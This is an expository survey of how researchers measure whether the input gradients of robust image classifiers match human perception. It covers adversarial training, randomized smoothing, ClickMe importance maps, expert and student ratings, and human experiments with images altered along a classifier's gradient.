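# Measuring how well a classifier's gradients match human perception

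## The observation and what a measure of it has to capture

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Its input gradient is the derivative of one of these numbers with respect to the pixel values. It gives, for every pixel and colour channel, how fast the number would rise if that value rose a little. Shown as a picture, the input gradient of an ordinary classifier looks mostly like static. For a robust classifier, one that keeps its answer when someone changes the image slightly to fool it, the input gradient often shows edges and outlines that a viewer recognises. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. The observation dates from 2018, and engineers still build on it. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites it as a reason to steer an image generator with a robust classifier.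 How to measure this alignment is much less settled, partly because the phrase "perceptually aligned gradients" covers several different things.

### Three gradients of one classifier

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied two uses of the input gradient to large image classifiers. The first is the gradient map, which shows how much each pixel matters to a class score. A linear classifier scores an image $x$ as $w^\top x + b$, so the size of each weight in $w$ measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but its gradient at an image gives the best linear approximation near that image, so the gradient can be used in place of $w$. The second use is gradient ascent on the image, which keeps the network fixed and changes the pixels of a starting image step by step along the gradient until the score of a chosen class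 is high.

"The output" is ambiguous here, though. The last layer of a classifier gives each class $i$ an unbounded number, the logit $f_i(x)$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{f_i} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_i$ of the correct class. Each of the three quantities has its own gradient. For a given class, the gradients of the loss and of the probability differ only in sign and length. The gradient of the logit is another matter:

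$$\nabla_x \log p_i = \nabla_x f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x f_j .$$

The probability gradient is the logit gradient of the class minus a weighted average over all classes, so whatever the classes share drops out. If brightening the sky raised every logit equally, the sky would appear in the logit gradient but not in the other two gradients. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) tested small changes along both directions in nine pretrained networks, using photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Steps along the plain logit gradient raised the logit, while steps along the contrastive version raised the probability and the accuracy.

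Logits have a worse problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all predictions, losses and loss gradients unchanged, because softmax ignores a common shift, but it changes the logit gradient by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on a pretrained network, where the alteration strongly distorted heatmaps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities. A measure that uses logit gradients could therefore give very different scores to two classifiers that agree on every image.

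People use logits anyway because an image can gain probability for one class simply by losing score for the others. Simonyan and colleagues noted this, and when they tried maximizing the probability, the results "were not visually prominent". Many papers do not make clear whether they use logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes this problem and reports that the results of gradient-based methods vary considerably with the choice.

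### Two ways to make a classifier robust

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, typically too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Adversarial training puts such changes into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

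The inner layer searches for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step along the input gradient to raise the loss and then moves the result back inside the permitted set $S$. The outer layer then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried on it. Since this training already uses the input gradient, it is less surprising that it changes what the gradient looks like.

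Randomized smoothing needs no attacks. It takes any base classifier, adds Gaussian noise to the image many times over, and returns the class that the base classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within a distance

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

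of the image, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most frequent class and the runner-up under the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so in practice sampling gives bounds that hold with high probability.

### How the observation arose

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) is mainly about a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and discusses gradients under "unexpected benefits". The team plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features of the object, while the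 standard networks' gradients had no pattern a person could make out. The team then used the gradients to alter images, allowing far larger changes than in training. With an adversarially trained network, the altered image often looked like another class to a viewer, whereas with a standard network it looked like a noisy copy of the original.

Their explanation is that people ignore small perturbations, so a classifier forced to ignore them too must rely on features closer to those people use. This is plausible, and the evidence for it is the pictures. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory". They also credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with an earlier, similar observation on digits and characters, in classifiers trained with a penalty on the gradient.

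Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the method of the second experiment to generate and edit images. To make a picture of a given class, they drew a blurry seed from a Gaussian distribution fitted to that class, then ran PGD to lower the loss for the class. With small changes, the same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras and sketches into photographs. The robust ImageNet classifier used to generate the samples was only 45% accurate. Most of the evidence is still example images, but the paper also includes some measurements. Compared with a leading image generator, the method did better on one standard score for generated images and worse on another. It was slightly better than ordinary interpolation at enlarging small photographs, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 against 21.30.

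Both papers used adversarial training, so the effect could have been a quirk of that method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, using a base network trained on noisy images but not adversarial ones. They ran 300 steps of gradient ascent from ImageNet photographs towards random target classes, and the target classes appeared in the images. With a lot of noise the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while with little noise it scattered parts of the object across the image. Some results were odd, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping solar dishes. Increasing the target class's logit made the images look more like the target than lowering the cross-entropy loss did, so Kaur and colleagues used the logit. Santurkar and colleagues had used the loss, so the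 two sets of images don't show quite the same quantity.

That extends the finding from one training method to two, but the kind of evidence is the same. According to the 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rest mostly on visualizations.

### One name, three phenomena

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, noticed that the literature had been using one name for different observations, and separated three:

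- the gradients of robust classifiers highlight the parts of an image that matter perceptually, and ignore distractors;
- following those gradients generates recognisable images;
- the gradient maps of smoothed classifiers look sharper than those of standard ones.

All of them share a name because they all concern the gradients of robust models, but their differences matter a good deal for measurement. Gradient maps often show only absolute values. In such a map, a gradient and its opposite look the same, even though following one raises the class score and following the other lowers it. Generation depends on hundreds of successive gradients, most of them computed at synthetic images rather than photographs, so a classifier could do well on highlighting and badly on generation.

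The sharper maps come from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, which predates the work on robust classifiers. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the static in gradient maps comes from derivatives that fluctuate wildly between images no person could tell apart. So they added noise to an image, typically 50 times, and averaged the resulting maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

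Kaur and colleagues followed this same average, with 20 noise samples, to generate their images. Smilkov and colleagues used an ordinary network, so averaging alone can make a standard classifier's gradients look better. A comparison between a smoothed classifier and a raw one therefore partly compares an average of gradients with a single gradient.

The same paper notes that a gradient map's appearance also depends on how it is displayed, so anyone who judges alignment by eye is also judging the display choices. Absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, but on digits the sign of the gradient carries information. A few pixels also have such large gradients that the rest of the map may look almost black unless those values are capped.

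Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients and asked whether robustness followed, so they needed a way to check that the training had worked. They called alignment a qualitative trait, wrote that "there are no quantitative metrics for assessing it", and inspected altered images, as Tsipras and colleagues had. They also explained that a metric is hard to define because there are countless ways to make a picture look more like a cat, and no single gradient is the correct one. Srinivas and colleagues list them as using the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for highlighting, but they tested generation. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the link between robustness and alignment as running in both directions, and the direction from alignment to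 robustness depends on deciding when a gradient counts as aligned.

### The score of the data and the data manifold

There is no correct answer to compare a gradient with, but the statistics of images can supply a substitute. Suppose $p(x)$ is the probability density of natural images. The score of the data is $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which a small change to the image makes it more probable fastest. This score is unrelated to a class score. Each class also has its own score, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which points towards more probable images of that class, such as cats or trucks. Nobody knows $p(x)$, but modern image generators contain a denoiser $D(x,\sigma)$, which takes an image with noise of size $\sigma$ and estimates the clean one. Subtracting the noisy image from this estimate and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives an estimate of the score of the noisy data. Srinivas and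 colleagues used this score estimate as their reference direction when they measured alignment with LPIPS, a distance between images fitted to human judgments.

The data manifold is a more geometric idea. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and picking them at random almost always produces static. Real photographs lie on a thin, curved surface within that space, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions. Srinivas and colleagues used 128 dimensions to estimate it. At any photograph, the directions that run along the surface, such as a change in the light or a slight turn of the head, form its tangent space. The other directions lead off the surface and add speckle to the image. Srinivas and colleagues also define a signal manifold, which keeps only the part of the image that carries information about the class. If cats and dogs both appear in front of every sort of background,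 the animal is signal and the background is a distractor.

These ideas connect to the choice of gradient. For an ideal classifier, one that knows the true distribution of every class (and with all classes equally common), Srinivas and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_x \log p(y{=}i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid y{=}j).$$

This is the softmax formula again, with class densities in place of logits. So even a perfect classifier's probability gradient is a difference between class scores, with the background cancelled, and it need not resemble the score of any one class. A logit gradient equals a class score only if the logit behaves like a log density, and a classifier can be accurate without this. Srinivas and Fleuret guessed that logits come to behave roughly this way anyway, and that this is why their gradients have structure. When they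 trained a network to behave more like this, its gradient maps improved, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

### Aligned with what, judged by whom, on which images

A measure has to specify what the gradient should align with. The candidates so far are the regions a person would point to, the look of the target class, the score of the data and the tangent space of the data manifold, and these may not coincide. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared the losses of 25 generative models with people's ratings of how natural images look. The loss on a single image, a rough stand-in for how improbable the image is under the model, barely tracked the ratings, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24. Differences in loss between paired images tracked them well. At least for single images, then, probability under a model and naturalness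 to a person are different targets. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those of what it calls a model's perceptual manifold. Even for the most robust models, the two sets of directions overlapped only slightly more than chance. Neither study measured input gradients, but their results make it risky to treat one kind of alignment as evidence of another.

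A measure also depends on who judges the match. In the founding papers, the authors did this themselves by looking at their own figures. Later writers sometimes forget this. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, describes robust gradients as matching "human perceptual judgments" and cites, among others, Kaur and colleagues, who showed pictures but recruited no one to judge them. The judges can be recruited people or a network fitted to human judgments. A network is easier to run and gives repeatable results, but gradient maps are unusual images, and a network fitted to judgments of photographs may not judge them as a person would.

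The choice of images can also decide the result. Each gradient is computed at one image, and the maps of Tsipras and colleagues come from unmodified test images, whereas generation takes most of its gradients far from any photograph. Handwritten digits have blank backgrounds, so testing on them cannot show whether a classifier ignores a distracting background. Santurkar and colleagues found that some of their robust classifiers failed to translate meaningfully between horses and zebras. They attributed such failures to tasks so easy that a classifier can rely on the background instead of the animal. A gradient that changes the grass and leaves the horse alone looks wrong to a person, but it may still accurately reflect what the classifier uses.

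## People compare gradient maps with what they find important

In the founding papers, researchers judged the gradient maps themselves. Later researchers recruited participants. Some collected maps of the image regions that people rely on and computed how closely a classifier's gradient map matches them. Others showed people the gradient maps and asked for ratings or choices. Both approaches use static maps, so neither shows how following the gradient changes an image.

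### How ClickMe turns mouse movements into a map

Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues gathered the largest collection of human maps, ClickMe, through an online game (*Learning what and where to attend*, 2018). A player saw an ImageNet photograph labelled with its category and painted over the parts most informative for recognising that category. After the first click, the game placed a 14 × 14 pixel bubble wherever the cursor went. As the player painted, a neural network classified the image from only the painted regions, with each bubble enlarged to 21 × 21 pixels. The round ended when the right category was among the network's top five guesses or after seven seconds, and finishing sooner earned more points. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, about 2.4 per image.

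A pixel's importance is the share of players who painted it. The maps tend to cover the faces of animals, even of snakes, and the wheels, engines and cockpits of vehicles.

Since the partner was a network, players might have learned what helps a network instead of what helps a person. Linsley and colleagues found no sign of this, as the 200 most frequent players succeeded in 53.64% of their earlier rounds and 53.61% of their later ones. In a separate experiment, 120 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. People who saw the regions that ClickMe ranks highest reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible. A second group, who saw the regions that attract attention when people look at a picture without any task, needed the whole image to reach theirs. So ClickMe maps mark regions that are enough for people to recognise an object, at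 least when the object is an animal seen briefly.

### Dividing by the agreement between people

To compare a gradient map with a human map, researchers rank the locations in each map by importance and correlate the ranks. This is Spearman's correlation. For $n$ locations without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of location $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

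Only the order counts, so brightness and contrast, which affect how a gradient map looks to a viewer, have no influence. People do not agree perfectly with each other either, and it would be unfair to expect a classifier to match them better than they match one another. The score is therefore a ratio:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\rho(\text{classifier}, \text{people})}{\rho(\text{people}, \text{people})}.$$

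Suppose a photograph of a dog has five regions, which people rank in the order face, body, legs, grass, sky. A classifier's gradient map ranks them grass, face, legs, body, sky. The rank differences are 1 for the face, 2 for the body, 3 for the grass, and 0 for the legs and sky. Their squares add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/120 = 0.30$. If the agreement between people is 0.66, the score is $0.30/0.66$, or about 45%.

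Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) got the figure of 0.66 in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* by randomly splitting the players into two halves 1,000 times and correlating the halves' maps. Linsley and colleagues had compared pairs of single players and found 0.58. With that figure, the same gradient map would score 52% rather than 45%, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable. A map could also score above 100%, because one that predicted the average player perfectly could agree with players better than they agree with each other.

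The bottom of the scale is more of a problem. When Linsley and colleagues correlated two players' maps of two *different* images, the average was 0.18. Dividing by 0.58 gives a human map of the wrong photograph a score of 31%, probably because the object is usually near the middle of the picture.

### Accurate classifiers match people less well

Fel and colleagues computed this score for the gradient maps of 84 networks trained on ImageNet. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%, which corresponds to a plain correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the score fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of images correctly but scored only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all ClickMe maps, a blob in the middle that is the same for every photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks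 scored higher than this average, so for the other half, the gradient map was no better a guide to what people find important than a guess that ignores the image.

Human maps are smooth, but a standard classifier's gradient map is noisy from pixel to pixel, so the correlation could be low even if the map favoured the right regions overall. Fel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with maps shrunk by factors of 4 and 16, and the trade-off between accuracy and alignment remained. It also appeared with a smaller collection of 200 maps from an earlier version of the game, in which both players were human. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, later reported across three benchmarks that alignment with primate vision levels off or worsens as networks become more accurate.

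This leaves the question about robust classifiers open. Thirteen of the 84 networks were trained against noise or adversarial examples, but Fel and colleagues analysed accuracy and did not compare robust classifiers with standard ones. A fair comparison would match the two groups on accuracy, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy and a robust classifier might score well simply because it is less accurate.

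Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match the human maps, using a method called the neural harmonizer. During training, the method computes the network's gradient map and shrinks both this map and the human one to several sizes. It rescales them to the same mean and spread, keeps only the above-average parts, and penalises the difference. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the match with human maps on images outside the training set rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy improved by 4%.

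A high score means less when the model was trained to achieve it, so results on another task are more informative. In an experiment with 199 people, Fel and colleagues revealed between 1% and 100% of the important regions of an image and measured how quickly accuracy rose as more became visible. The harmonized transformer's curve was closer to the human one, although its training had not targeted this. However, the transformer's attention maps, another view of where it looks, correlated 0.38 with ClickMe after the training and 0.393 without it. The training changed the gradient maps a great deal but the attention maps hardly at all, so conclusions about where the network looks depend on which map is used.

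The timed experiment also tests whether networks that agree more with people about where to look also agree more with them about how to use what is there. With the harmonized networks excluded, alignment on ClickMe and alignment in the timed experiment had a correlation of 0.51. For the smaller collection of maps, the correlation was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still includes the ClickMe score among its six benchmarks of human alignment.

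### Where adversarial attacks land

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) examines robust classifiers more directly, using an attack in place of the gradient map. The researchers tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. For every network and photograph, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network give a wrong answer, using three steps of PGD and a binary search over the permitted size. PGD follows the input gradient of the loss, so the resulting change is closely related to a gradient map. They recorded the size of each change and its Spearman correlation with the ClickMe map.

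Attacks on more accurate networks needed larger changes, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the size of the change. But these changes fell less on the regions that people use, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. The most accurate network, at 89.57%, had an alignment of −0.15, and attacks on it mainly altered the background. A network with 78.98% accuracy had an alignment of 0.38.

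The study also included four networks of one architecture that Linsley and colleagues had adversarially trained at different strengths. Fooling these networks took large changes to the image, and the changes were moderately aligned with the human maps. No other network without harmonizer training combined the two. This is limited support for the idea that robust gradients are closer to human perception. Attacks on these networks still affected the surroundings at least as much as the object, and only attacks on the harmonized networks concentrated on the object. The most accurate network had negative alignment but resisted changes about as large as the adversarially trained ones did, so a network can resist small changes without agreeing with people about where the important parts of an image are.

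An attack with only three steps is fairly weak, so it could overstate how much change a network withstands. To check this, Linsley and colleagues ran a much slower and stronger attack on 100 of the networks with 100 images. The two attacks gave similar results, correlating at 0.71 for size and 0.87 for alignment. A more serious limit is that the conclusions about robust classifiers rest on a small sample of four networks, all of the same design.

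### What a location map leaves out

A ClickMe map has one number for each location, and that number is never negative. An input gradient has three numbers for each location, one per colour channel, and each has a sign. A comparison has to collapse the three into one, commonly by taking the largest absolute value:

$$m_i = \max_c |g_{i,c}| .$$

The ClickMe score uses the gradient's absolute values, so reversing every sign, or flipping signs at random pixel by pixel, does not change it. Yet following the original gradient might draw a whisker, while following the randomly flipped one would add speckle. Swapping the red and blue channels everywhere does not change the score either. The comparison can therefore test whether a gradient highlights the parts of an image that matter to people, but not whether following the gradient would generate a recognisable image.

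The players' task has the same limit, because they marked what makes a dog recognisable as a dog and were not asked how the picture would have to change to look like a cat. Turning a dog into a cat and turning it into a wolf could both mostly involve changing the ears and muzzle. The gradients for these two quite different changes would then have nearly the same location map.

Much of the score may come from finding the object. Linsley and colleagues (2018) trained a network's internal attention on the human maps, and it then scored 89% on matching new human maps, compared with 64% without this training. When they replaced each human map with a plain rectangle around the painted area, the network reached 76%, about half of the improvement. These figures are for attention, so the share for gradient maps could differ.

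In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object more generally that scoring a map against human annotations assumes the classifier relies on the features people use. Classifiers often rely on other features, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the map explains the classifier badly or the classifier differs from people.

### Radiologists and students rate the maps

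Researchers can also show people the maps and ask what they think of them. In 2020 the survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that an in-depth human study of robust models was still missing. Studies that compare robust and standard classifiers' gradient maps this way are still rare, but two give detailed numbers.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, asked six radiologists to rate gradient maps for 100 chest X-rays, 100 knee MRI scans and 100 CT images of the lung. The scale ran from 0, if the highlighted spots had no relation to the disease, to 5, if the relation was clear and unambiguous. They tested a standard network, an adversarially trained network, and an adversarially trained network with separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images. These layers rescale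 the network's internal activations, and keeping them separate helped preserve accuracy.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw 60 gradient maps for small photographs from CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing. The maps came from three networks, one of which combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs internal activations. They appeared in random order, and the students didn't know which network had produced each one. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the map was sufficient to understand the decision, and how much they agreed that it made them trust the classification. At the end, they saw maps from all three networks side by side and chose the easiest to understand.

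| | Standard | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, with the extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, X-ray (0 to 5) | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI (0 to 5) | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT (0 to 5) | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| Bhusal and colleagues, sufficiency (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

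In both studies people preferred the maps of the robust networks, so others share the impression reported in the founding papers. The radiologists' ratings are more informative, because a radiologist knows where the disease is and can compare the map with it. On knee scans, however, adversarial training alone barely helped, and the maps often highlighted fluid in the joint, which accompanies many conditions. Even the best average rating, 2.69, is only a little above the middle of the scale, and individual ratings varied a lot.

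The students' ratings of trust are harder to interpret. Judging by the maps alone, they put more trust in the adversarially trained network, although it was wrong about twice as often as the standard network on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images (80.5% accuracy against 90.9%). Under attack, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, at 54.3% against 4.8%. The students described the standard network's maps as too noisy, and after a year of computer vision they had probably learned to see speckle as a fault. Neither study asked people to rate a SmoothGrad map of the standard network, which averages away much of the speckle without changing the classifier. It is therefore unclear whether the ratings reflect a preference for robust classifiers' gradients or for clean pictures.

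### Whether maps help people predict a classifier

People can find a map convincing and still learn little from it. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 participants online to measure what people learn from maps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new images, without maps. The usefulness of a type of map is the accuracy of participants who studied with it divided by the accuracy of those who saw no maps, so a value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

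The team tried three tasks. In the first, the classifier had learned to separate huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to a layperson. In the third, it had to separate kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet photographs, and half of its answers on the images shown were wrong. Plain gradient maps had a usefulness of 1.06 for the huskies, 1.13 for the leaves and 1.00 for the foxes, and only the result for the leaves was statistically significant. SmoothGrad maps reached 1.20, 1.13 and 0.93. Averaging the gradients, as SmoothGrad does, seems to have helped with the huskies but made no difference with the leaves, and none of the six types of map tested helped with the foxes. The earlier *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used a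 different type of map and had a similar outcome. Participants learned about some features that the network responds to, but the maps helped them very little to predict its answers on new images.

Colin and colleagues did not ask whether participants liked the maps, so their study is only indirect evidence about pleasing maps. Their closest measure was simplicity, based on how well a map compresses as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful with the huskies, but there was no clear pattern with the leaves. They tested only standard classifiers, and the cleaner maps of a robust classifier might be more useful.

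Their explanation for the foxes suggests a limit that cleaner maps would not remove. A map can show that the classifier relies on the ears, but not whether it responds to pointed ears or round ones. This hardly matters with huskies and wolves, because snow and grass look very different. Colin and colleagues tested this explanation by using LPIPS to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look in each task. The maps helped less when these regions looked more alike, and for the two foxes they looked very similar with every type of map the team used.

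## People respond to images altered along a classifier's gradient

An importance map leaves out the gradient's direction because it discards signs and colour channels. To test the direction, an experimenter can change a photograph along the gradient and ask people what they see. If the gradient for "cat", computed at a photograph of a dog, points towards something cat-like, the changed photograph should look more like a cat to people who know nothing about gradients. This is a more direct test than asking people to rate maps, because participants see only a picture and cannot favour a map for looking clean.

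### Changing a photograph within a budget

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran this test with 119 people recruited online. They altered the images using gradients from four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. One version was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained with perturbations of length up to 1, 3 and 10, respectively.

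The length of a change $\delta$ is $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, summed over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. Each value is between 0 and 1, so no two images can be more than 388 apart. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on changes of length up to 30, because people can still recognise the object after random changes of that size. A change of length 30 spread evenly over the image would shift every value by about 0.08, or 20 of the usual 256 brightness levels.

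Within such a pixel budget $\epsilon$, they used PGD, the same procedure that adversarial training uses:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k + \eta\, \nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta_k), y)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon$ shortens any change that exceeds the budget. For untargeted changes, $y$ is the correct class and the steps raise its loss, whatever the picture turns into. For targeted changes, $y$ is a class chosen in advance and the sign is reversed, so the steps lower its loss. The number of steps grew with the budget, from 200 to 2,000.

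Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. After a short blank, participants chose among nine buttons in random positions, with no time limit: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Some trials showed a plain circle or triangle. Gaziv and colleagues used the errors on these trials to estimate how often each person answered at random, then corrected for it.

### Robust classifiers change what people report

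With the guide trained at 3 and a pixel budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. Changes of the same length guided by the standard classifier had almost no effect. The 90% figure alone is weak evidence of alignment, because a picture damaged beyond recognition would also count as a success.

The targeted changes are more informative. About 60% of answers named the target category, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. Someone who still clearly saw a dog would choose "cat" even less often. Changes made with the standard classifier's gradients again had no effect. Gaziv and colleagues also tried mixing each photograph with a random photograph of the target category, scaled down to the same budget. This did not change people's answers at any budget up to 30.

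The effect on people's answers also depended on the budget used in adversarial training. Images altered using the network trained at 1 changed people's answers less than those made with the network trained at 3. Training at 10 worked about as well as training at 3 for targeted changes but disrupted people's answers less at a given pixel budget. Gaziv and colleagues also estimated how large a change had to be before people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. They estimated 9 for the network trained at 3 and 11 for the one trained at 10, while changes of up to 30 were not enough for the network trained at 1. By this measure, alignment does not keep rising with the strength of adversarial training, although three training budgets are too few to locate the best one.

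Comparing people with the guide network would be unfair, because PGD optimised the pictures against that network and can't do the same to a person. Gaziv and colleagues therefore compared people with a surrogate, a second network of the same type trained from a different random start. People needed changes about twice as large as the robust surrogate did to be disrupted equally often. The gap was far larger for the standard classifier, because its surrogate was very sensitive to changes that people hardly reacted to. Adversarial training had closed most, but not all, of the gap between network and people.

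Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The targeted changes also worked on other starting pictures, with success rates of 51% for photographs of the same animals from another source and 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media.

### What nine buttons can hide

Starting from pure noise gave the highest success rate, 70%, but Gaziv and colleagues note that for some target categories the resulting pictures were often unconvincing. The task has nine buttons and no "none of these" option, so it measures which label fits best even when none fits well. For example, a person who sees a vague lump with something like legs may well press "crab".

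An earlier dispute concerned the same problem. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could reliably predict the labels networks give to adversarial images, including images that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that much of this agreement came from educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and on the few labels offered. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement dropped to near chance.

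This objection applies less to the experiment with nine animals, because every picture came with the same nine labels and the standard classifier's pictures had no effect in the same task. The comparison between guides is therefore still valid, but the 60% is probably higher than the share of pictures that people would call a cat without being offered the word. One remedy is to ask people first whether the picture shows anything at all. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) did this with synthetic handwritten digits. One group judged whether each picture was a digit, and a network trained on their answers helped steer the generation of new pictures. After that, 246 people said which digit they saw, in 123,000 trials.

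Forced choice can also reveal effects that people would never mention. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which was more like a cat, even if neither looked like one. An ensemble of networks guided the changes, which shifted each colour value by at most 16 of the 256 levels, and in some cases by at most 2. Across three experiments with more than 1,100 participants, choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted, by only a few percentage points on average and by more for larger changes. This bias also appeared when the second picture carried a mirror image of the same perturbation, which has the same size and statistics but no longer fits the photograph. People may therefore have some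 sensitivity to a standard classifier's changes even when those changes don't affect what they name.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Without using gradients, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier put high probability on "lion" and the other on "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used in the search agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, although the majority choice among the other participants predicted those choices with at least 85% accuracy.

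The four scores have to average 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches the person's choice on every picture. That average therefore does not count against the classifiers, but the scores do show that none of the four did better at the expense of the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people more often.

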